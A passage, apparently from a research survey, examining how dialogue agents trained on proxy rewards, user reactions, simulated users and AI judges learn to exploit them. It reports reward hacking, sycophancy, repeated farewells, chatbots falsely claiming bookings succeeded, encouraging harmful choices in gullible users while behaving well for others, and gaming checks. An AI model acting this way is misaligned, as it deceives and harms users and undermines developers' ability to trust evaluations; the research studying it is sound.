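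In the 2019 experiment, which used a stronger starting model, ratings fell again after training, but user reactions barely differed. The starting model's ratings totalled 18.59, against 13.98 and 14.67 for the KL-control agents. The reaction scores were −0.05 for the starting model and 0.01 and 0.03 for the KL-control agents. The fall in ratings is therefore better established than the rise in reactions.

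### Kind phrases and repetition

The KL-control agents wrote more realistic sentences than the plain Q-learning agent, but their tone changed. One answered "what's up?" by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". The team noticed the shift after training and measured it by counting phrases from fixed lists of polite phrases (such as "no worries"), cheerful phrases (such as "glad") and supportive phrases (such as "keep your head up").

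The kind phrases probably spread because of how users responded to them, since the 2019 reward did not score the agent's own tone. Jaques and colleagues presume that such language had led to positive reactions in the stored conversations. In their sample, the user answers the remark about not being alone with "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" A message like that counts as positive, although the user may only be returning a courtesy. The agent trained purely to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one trained to draw out longer messages became very polite. The explanation is less clear for the 2020 results, because that reward also directly favored a positive tone from the agent.

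The trained agents also became more repetitive, even though avoiding repetition made up 0.30 of the 2020 reward. Lower diversity scores account for more than a third of the drop in total rating. The team hypothesizes that, with so little data, the agents narrowed their replies to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

The results therefore suggest proxy exploitation but don't rule out other explanations. User reactions improved while repetition got worse, so the combined reward may not have risen. The small dataset might have lowered quality even with a perfect reward. The team also chose the reward weights and when to stop training by chatting with the agents, which would tend to screen out the worst cases. A cleaner test would be to follow one agent through training and check whether its ratings fall while its total reward rises.

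### One reward at a time

The 2020 experiment also trained agents on single rewards, using KL-control, Ψ-learning and the pessimistic estimate:

| Single reward | Total rating | User reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Shared words | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| User's positive tone | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| User's laughter | 14.28 | 0.01 |
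| Asking questions | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Similar meaning | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| Agent's own positive tone | 12.05 | 0.14 |

Of the eight agents, the one rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the best user reactions but received the lowest total rating. Raters gave it 3.20 for empathy, slightly above the starting model's 3.08, but only 1.88 for diversity, compared with the starting model's 4.05, so it apparently came across as kind but monotonous. A developer who relied on user reactions would have picked this agent. Across all eight, reactions and total ratings correlated at only about −0.2, so reactions did not predict overall quality.

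Rewarding agents for avoiding repetition gave the best result, perhaps because it countered the main fault of the other trained agents. No agent trained on a single reward scored above the starting model's 16.03, though with margins of about two points, most of these agents are hard to rank. The question reward did little damage here. Under KL-control, the agent trained only on this reward scored 14.05, and its relatedness score of 2.65 was above the starting model's 2.43.

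### Choosing words or whole utterances

The same question reward produced both the best and the worst agent in a related experiment. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, compared two ways of applying a reward. The usual one adjusts the probability of each word. Their alternative also adjusts an earlier choice, a list of numbers z that represents the coming utterance as a whole. Its loss is

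L = −(α·R_z·ln p(z|s) + β·R_w·ln π(a|z, s)),

where R_z and R_w are the future rewards credited to the choice of z and to the words a, and α and β set how strongly each affects training. In practice they used the same rewards for both. The agents learned by talking to a fixed copy of themselves, for three turns each, because longer conversations tended to fall apart.

The five rewards were for positive tone, questions, little repetition, similarity to the user's message and low toxicity. With the question reward alone, the word-level agent earned more reward than the utterance-level agent because it learned one question and kept repeating it. Human raters gave the word-level agent a total of 9.80, the lowest of the ten single-reward agents, and the utterance-level agent 14.14, the highest. The four ratings behind these published totals add up to more, 11.23 and 15.48, but the gap is large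 either way. As with the baselines that Niu and Bansal compared, the agent that earned less reward conversed better.

The agent with the repeated question was rated worst but had the longest chats of the ten, at 12.98 on average. Saleh and colleagues had measured chat length as a sign of engagement, and ranking the agents by it would have put this one first.

They then combined all five rewards, expecting conflicts between them to make exploitation harder. For instance, a repeated question would lose reward for repetition. On a scale from 4 to 28, the utterance-level agent scored 14.49, the starting model 14.27 and the word-level agent 13.84. The utterance-level agent's lead of 0.22 is too small to count as a clear improvement. Combining rewards does not reliably prevent exploitation. In the 2020 offline experiment, the Ψ-learning agent trained on eight rewards scored 11.30, lower than every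 agent trained on a single reward, although different people may have rated the two groups.

Rewards of this kind can still achieve a narrow aim. Penalizing toxicity cut the share of replies with swear words from 1.5 percent to less than 0.5 percent, and the utterance-level agent trained with this penalty received one of the higher ratings, 12.82.

### Rewarding what a question finds out

More recent work rewards what a question achieves instead of its form. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a teaching agent with simulated students, each assigned a preference for either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn, a separate model estimated the probability that the student had the assigned preference. The agent was rewarded for raising this probability, which it could do by asking a useful question, and also received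 its ordinary reward for the conversation.

One version of the extra reward was p − ½ after every turn. Suppose the first question raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and p stays there. The agent receives 0.4 per turn, or 4 over ten turns and 8 over twenty. Agents trained with this reward did prolong their conversations. Another version rewarded only the increase in log p, log p_(t+1) − log p_t. In the same example, it gives about 0.59 for the useful question and nothing afterward, so prolonging the conversation doesn't increase the total.

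An AI judge compared both agents with one trained without the extra reward. For conversation quality, it preferred the agent with the per-turn reward in 40.5 percent of comparisons and the one with the logarithmic gain in 57.5 percent. Removing the incentive for length was not enough, since an agent rewarded for the plain gain, p_(t+1) − p_t, was also preferred in only 40.25 percent.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for the estimating model's certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. In one conversation, the agent kept pushing hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. The researchers attribute this to the agent steering the conversation to make the student look like one particular type. An ordinary reward that didn't account for student preferences also encouraged this steering.

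Models can also learn to ask too many questions when no one explicitly rewards questions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports unnecessary clarifying questions in a model trained against a small AI judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter counseling agent on a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The agent learned to ask several questions in one reply and to end with a question offering two options. By the end of training, about 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay". Its reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, a test of mental health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

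Baldo and colleagues note that a multi-part question is not necessarily harmful in a counseling session, but becomes a problem when it appears in many different contexts. They therefore trained another agent over several turns with a simulated patient, so that the reward model received the agent's earlier replies and might penalize repetition. This agent also produced stacked questions and two-option endings, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell.

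## What happens when real users' reactions are the reward?

Chatbot companies can cheaply collect hearts and thumbs-up from the people who use their products. But a reaction records how someone felt about a message in the moment, which may have little to do with whether the message helped. In 2025, a chatbot that Meta trained partly on heart reactions received more hearts, but it also said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions. The same year, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

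### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to train the chatbot on these hearts. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users stayed. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

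No user is present to react to a reply written during training, so the team built a reward model to predict hearts. They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and raised the share of hearted replies in this data to 10 percent, about a hundred times the natural rate. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the hearted one higher 85 percent of the time. The team also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often real users hearted replies when they tried those versions.

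The model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes penalized proper refusals of unsafe requests, because users seldom react to refusals with a heart.

The team therefore combined the reward model for hearts with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were trained on the judgments of annotators paid to assess replies according to written guidelines. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 for all three chatbots the team trained, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each chatbot started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt, the algorithm sampled four replies and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. The team then randomly assigned users to the three chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

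| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three chatbots received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million messages. The smaller gain, about 97 hearts, is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 187.

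Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. These figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from people rating the new replies. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. If the published scores are the model's raw output, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline chatbot and the one trained at the higher weight means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time, which is a moderate loss. The gap of 0.07 at the lower weight would correspond to about 52 percent, a slight loss.

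### Why farewells earned hearts

People often send a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so the reward model learned that farewells predict hearts. The prediction was correct for conversations that were ending anyway, but training the chatbot on this reward made it say goodbye to people who had not finished. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version trained with more weight on hearts said goodbye in reply after reply. In another sample, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting.

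Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending, and a reply that ends with a question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation going.

Han and colleagues reported visible exploitation only at the higher weight. At the lower weight they saw no repeated goodbyes, but messages with "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved. These changes are easy to miss when reading a modest number of transcripts.

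Farewells explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would add about 2 percent to the total, but the actual increase was 28 percent. Farewells without the word "bye" may have added more, but the most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users probably wanted a warmer chatbot. The study therefore found both a clear case of exploitation and a change in style that may have been partly an improvement.

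Reply length hardly changed, because the team knew that longer replies are a common exploit and had made sure beforehand that the reward model did not much favor them. The dialogue model learned a less familiar exploit instead, the farewells. To discourage these, the team suggested counting hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

Another team at Meta found the same problem with thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "have a good night" are common. They also gave it to the final answer rather than to early clarifying questions, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over clarification. Some kinds of conversation also drew a higher ratio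 of positive to negative reactions, so a model could predict the reaction from the topic without assessing the reply's quality. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score when choosing which replies the next version should imitate.

### Rewarding whatever keeps people talking

A user's next message is also a reaction, and is far more common than a heart. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, and the messages users wrote next. For each signal in those messages, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Choosing among replies this way isn't reinforcement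 learning, but it similarly favors high-scoring replies. BlenderBot had about 3 billion parameters and was much weaker than current chatbots.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The preference margin below is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. An AI judge labeled the other properties, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time.

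| Signal | Preference margin | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies positively, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User replies joyfully, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

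Selecting replies to prolong the conversation made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly, without making people like its replies better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people may get them to send one more message. The evidence for this harm is weak because each percentage comes from 200 replies. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0 to 12.5 percent is only seven replies and could easily be chance, while the rise in controversial replies is of borderline statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that using the joy signal halved controversial replies, but the researchers note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

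The timing of the reward can explain why the heart-trained chatbot asked fewer questions while BlenderBot asked for more information. Users tend to send hearts when a conversation ends, but they send another message only if the conversation continues.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on customers' behavior, sometimes releasing a new version after only five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to a program. A bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and its rate of editing fell. The team noticed the decline and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the team discarded conversations with invalid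 commands and so never penalized them.

### How approval produces sycophancy

If people approve of replies that agree with them, a reward for approval can make an agent sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Consider a user who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the reply's reward, and let β be the strength of training, where a higher β means a weaker KL penalty. If training finds the best policy for its objective, the share of agreeing replies changes by

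Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

where the covariance and the average E are both taken over the starting model's replies. The denominator is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to have a higher value of e^(βr).

In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns d more reward than every correcting one. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the trained model agrees with probability

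p′ = p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p).

Suppose the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and d is 1. The trained model then agrees 40 percent of the time with β = 1 and 65 percent with β = 2. If the starting model agrees only 1 percent of the time, these figures are about 3 and 7 percent. The effect is largest on questions where the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

When training is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can raise sycophancy even if corrections receive higher rewards on average, because exponential weighting gives the highest rewards much more influence.

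Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who judge the replies. They studied human raters' comparisons of replies, so a reward based on raters' judgments can have this bias too. Such differences were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration they considered. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to thumbs-up from users.

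### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

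The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

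OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison of the same model trained with and without the new reward. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but how much is unknown. An earlier and shorter OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more generally to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

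Several checks before release failed to stop the update:

- Automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

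OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call." According to New York Times reporting summarized by The Decoder, the chosen version had won its trial because users returned to it more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's account differs on whether anyone had identified the problem before release.

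The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on evidence similar to that used for the new reward. In its user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior or personality problems, even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

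### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers cannot ethically train a chatbot to harm real users, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated ones. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model rated the conversations as those users, and the algorithm trained on the best- and worst-rated ones. The experiments covered four situations:

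- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
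- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme positions.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98 percent seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harm in the first group and behave properly with everyone else, even when the background information did not call the first group gullible. A developer who read a random sample of these conversations would see mostly good advice.

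Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75 percent of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The team also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, which the judge was less likely to catch.

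Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behavior, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Their results show what training can do with such reactions, but not how often real people react this way.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An automatic classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, with severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. But the experiment with 2 percent of users suggests that even uncommon reactions can affect training.

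The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Thumbs-up remained more common than average when a transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, but were much less common when it showed that the user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret.

### Are users better judges than annotators?

Han and colleagues defend using user reactions as the reward because annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Users with a real problem also know what they want, which annotators have to guess.

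Annotators' verdicts have serious flaws. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, the resulting reward models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only about 60 percent of the time, or about 72 percent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Models can also learn to exploit these verdicts. A reward model trained on preference judgments scored the twelfth version of Meta's character model above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations. But with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9 percent. The model also used far too many emojis.

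In Meta's case, users' behavior revealed a problem that the reward model had missed, whereas the results of the GPT-4o trial obscured one. One likely reason is that Meta's main reward came from preference judgments, so its engagement measures were a partly independent check. Even so, engagement shows only that people kept using the chatbot, not that it helped them.

Users are also easier to exploit than annotators in one respect, as Williams and colleagues point out. Users often describe their hopes and weaknesses in the conversation, so an agent can learn a different trick for each kind of person. The agent usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

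Sharma and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because besides the thumbs data they tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The reward model thus did not favor these replies as strongly as raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did little to screen them out. The comparison is imperfect because the thumbs came from real conversations, while the prompts were artificial.

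Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get work done. This defense is more convincing when users react after they have seen the result. Cursor measures whether Composer's edits remain in the customer's program, and in a live test its training raised this figure by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. A programmer will often find out within the hour that an edit doesn't work. But a customer told about a booking that doesn't exist may find out only at the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up, and someone whose false belief a chatbot has confirmed may never find out.

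## Do task success, simulated users and AI judges give safer rewards?

Developers who distrust politeness scores and heart reactions can instead reward an agent for completing a task, satisfying a simulated user or scoring well with an AI judge. A polite phrase alone is less likely to earn these rewards, but agents have exploited all three. Negotiating agents repeated the same demand until a simulated opponent gave in, and a small AI judge gave rising scores to replies that people never preferred. Training with simulated users has produced some of the largest reported gains, but mostly on tests that also use simulated users.

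### Negotiators rewarded only for the deal

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to bargain in English. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points. A player's reward is the value of the items it gets, or 0 if the two fail to agree. The reward therefore measures the stated goal exactly and does not depend on wording.

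The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practiced against a partner. When both sides kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore used a fixed copy of the imitation model as the partner. They also made one imitation update after every four reward updates.

Some of their agents also planned ahead. Before each message, such an agent wrote ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. The table gives average points, with failed negotiations counted as 0:

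| Agent | Points against simulated partner | Points against people | Deals with simulated partner | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The loss may be due to chance, but the gain clearly did not carry over. Lewis and colleagues say their trained agents outperformed the imitation model with people. For reinforcement learning alone, this is true only when failed negotiations are excluded (6.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model).

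The agents that optimized for points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, but people often walked away, even though that earned them nothing. The agent that combined both methods also frustrated people by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. In the human negotiations, those words usually came near the end, so the agent had probably learned that they help to close a deal. It used them as a surface feature, like "please", even though the reward did not score wording.

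Some agents also feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a concession. This tactic wins real points, so it counts as exploitation only if the designers wanted an honest negotiator, which the reward did not specify.

### Separating the plan from the words

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) reports a more extreme case in the same game. Its word-level agent, which used the reward to adjust the probability of each word, insisted on "hat" and "ball" until the simulated partner gave in. By the end of training, it used only five different messages across 200 test scenarios, despite the same regular imitation updates.

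Their remedy splits the writing of a reply into two steps:

p(x|c) = p(x|z)·p(z|c).

Here c is the conversation so far, z is a code for what the reply should do, and x is the reply's wording. The code consists of ten choices, each among 20 options. The network first learns by imitation to choose z and to turn it into words. The reward then changes only how the network chooses z. Saleh and colleagues later let the reward adjust both the plan and the words.

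Zhao and colleagues also tried both methods on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which an assistant helps with tasks such as finding a train. A script checks whether the assistant's replies recommend something suitable and contain the requested information. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts what people wrote, so lower values indicate more human-like language.

| Agent | Task score before and after reward training | Perplexity before and after |
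|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, word-level | 3.75 → 7.61 points | 5.23 → 8.23 |
| Negotiation, code-level | 2.65 → 7.27 points | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| MultiWOZ, word-level | 61.0% → 79.1% success | 3.98 → 17.11 |
| MultiWOZ, code-level | 57.4% → 79.2% success | 4.05 → 5.22 |

On MultiWOZ, the word-level agent learned to exploit the script by stringing together train numbers, places and days in broken sentences. Its success rate was almost identical to that of the code-level agent, which wrote usable replies. Adding one imitation update for every 100 reward updates improved the word-level agent's language but limited its success rate.

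The code-level agent also drifted, though less than the word-level agent. Its word overlap with the human replies fell from 19.1 to 12.8, while the word-level agent's fell from 18.9 to 1.4. Fixing the wording also doesn't make the simulated partner more realistic. In the negotiation game, the code-level agent went from 58 different messages to 202 and used several tactics, including asking what the partner wanted. But its score of 7.27 in the game came from playing the simulated partner, and the earlier negotiators' results with people show how misleading such a score can be.

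### Tricking the model that answers

In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on guessing games. In one, the agent had 20 questions to identify one of 100 cities and lost a point for each question until it named the right city. Another small model answered the questions. The agent learned to trick this model into revealing the city's name, so the researchers replaced any answer that contained the name with "I cannot answer that question."

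After that change, some conversations still ended in meaningless repetition, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the answering model. In one example, the agent learned that the city's main language was Mandarin Chinese and ruled out Shanghai. It then repeated "Is the city you are from Taipei" many times in a single message, and the answering model replied "Yes". Asking once might have worked just as well, so the repetition may have been a harmless behavior that the reward failed to remove.

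In another of their games, an agent trying to guess a household object asked nine times in a row whether it was a clarinet, although the answer was no each time. Every question lowered its score by a point, so the repetition came from incompetence rather than exploitation.

The negotiation and city games measured success correctly. Their weak point was the model on the other side, because its reactions determined whether the agent succeeded.

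### A small judge with the right answer

An AI judge can score a reply without simulating the user. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, published in January 2026, tested such a judge by training a model on the narrow task of predicting the next line a person had written in an everyday conversation. The model and the judge were both versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge compared each prediction with the real line and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

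This judge had two advantages over a politeness classifier. It was given the right answer, and the researchers had checked its criteria. They had dropped scores for style and intention because even a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed poorly with people on them. On the two remaining criteria, Claude's scores correlated at more than 0.5 with both the human ratings and the small judge's scores.

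The researchers trained models with and without a written reasoning step before the reply. They measured the average log-probability each model gave to the real line, where values closer to 0 are better. Two people also compared 100 of each model's lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Judge's score, out of 2 | Log-probability of real line | Wins against real line |
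|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| AI judge | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| AI judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the real line | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the predictions got worse, and reasoning strengthened both trends. The models wrote very long replies, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, and became excessively polite. Some copied recent lines word for word. Others put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably because one of them might match the real line.

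The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. This is only weak evidence that a stronger judge would be safe, because the model had learned to exploit the small judge's weaknesses. A model trained against Claude might have learned tricks that work on Claude.

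The task also makes some of these habits look worse than they would elsewhere, because people are brief in everyday conversation, whereas an assistant may have good reason to give a long, courteous answer. The best method in the table uses no judge and instead rewards reasoning that makes the real human reply more probable. But it needs a human reply to match, and it teaches a model to talk like the people in the data, whether or not their replies were helpful.

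### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

A simulated user can respond to the whole conversation, so its reactions can reflect changing needs without a rubric that changes from turn to turn. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used this idea to train a 7-billion-parameter model in emotional support. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the agent's replies, the simulator takes three steps:

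1. It reasons about how the reply would make this person feel.
2. It updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. It writes the person's next message.

The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, the emotion score falls to 0 or ten turns have passed. The agent's reward is the final score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because written reasoning accompanies each change in the score. But a language model produces both the reasoning and the score, so nobody can check the score as they could check a sum.

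The best version raised the average final emotion score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. The benchmark used new scenarios but the same kind of simulated user as in training, played by DeepSeek-V3. In casual conversations, which were not part of training, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

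The best agent wrote down its thoughts before each reply. Agents trained without this step tended to settle on generic reassurance, such as "I'm here for you". When trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used alternative to GRPO, the agent without written thoughts also collapsed.

Wang and colleagues then tried a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted 33 percent of the agent's support strategies instead of 52 percent. They trained agents with each user and tested them with both:

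| Training | Ordinary user | Demanding user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, written thoughts | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary user, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding user, written thoughts | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding user, no written thoughts | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the demanding user gave worse results even when the agent was tested with the same user. The researchers suggest that a weak agent rarely pleases such a user and so gets too little feedback to learn from. In the table, the best agent also scored about 20 points lower with a user more reserved than the one it had trained with.

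The reward may also encourage sycophancy. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. Agreeing presumably raises the emotion score even when the user was at fault. Praise and deeper expressions of empathy both became more common during training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as genuine empathy, but an agent learning to flatter would also praise more. They present better evidence that longer replies, another possible exploit, did not explain the higher scores.

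### The same comfort in every turn

Generic reassurance can look fine in a single reply but become tiresome over a conversation. To measure repetition, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, sorted the sentences of supportive replies into ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. When human supporters used a move in one turn, they used it again in the next 27 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models, did so 50 to 56 percent of the time. Users tended to be less willing to return to a supporter that repeated moves more, though the correlation was modest (about −0.29).

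Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models with a reward model for the quality of counseling replies. In some versions they added a reward for variety. One such reward measures how much the mix of moves has changed since the previous turn:

D = Σ_k q_t(k) · log[q_t(k) / q_(t−1)(k)].

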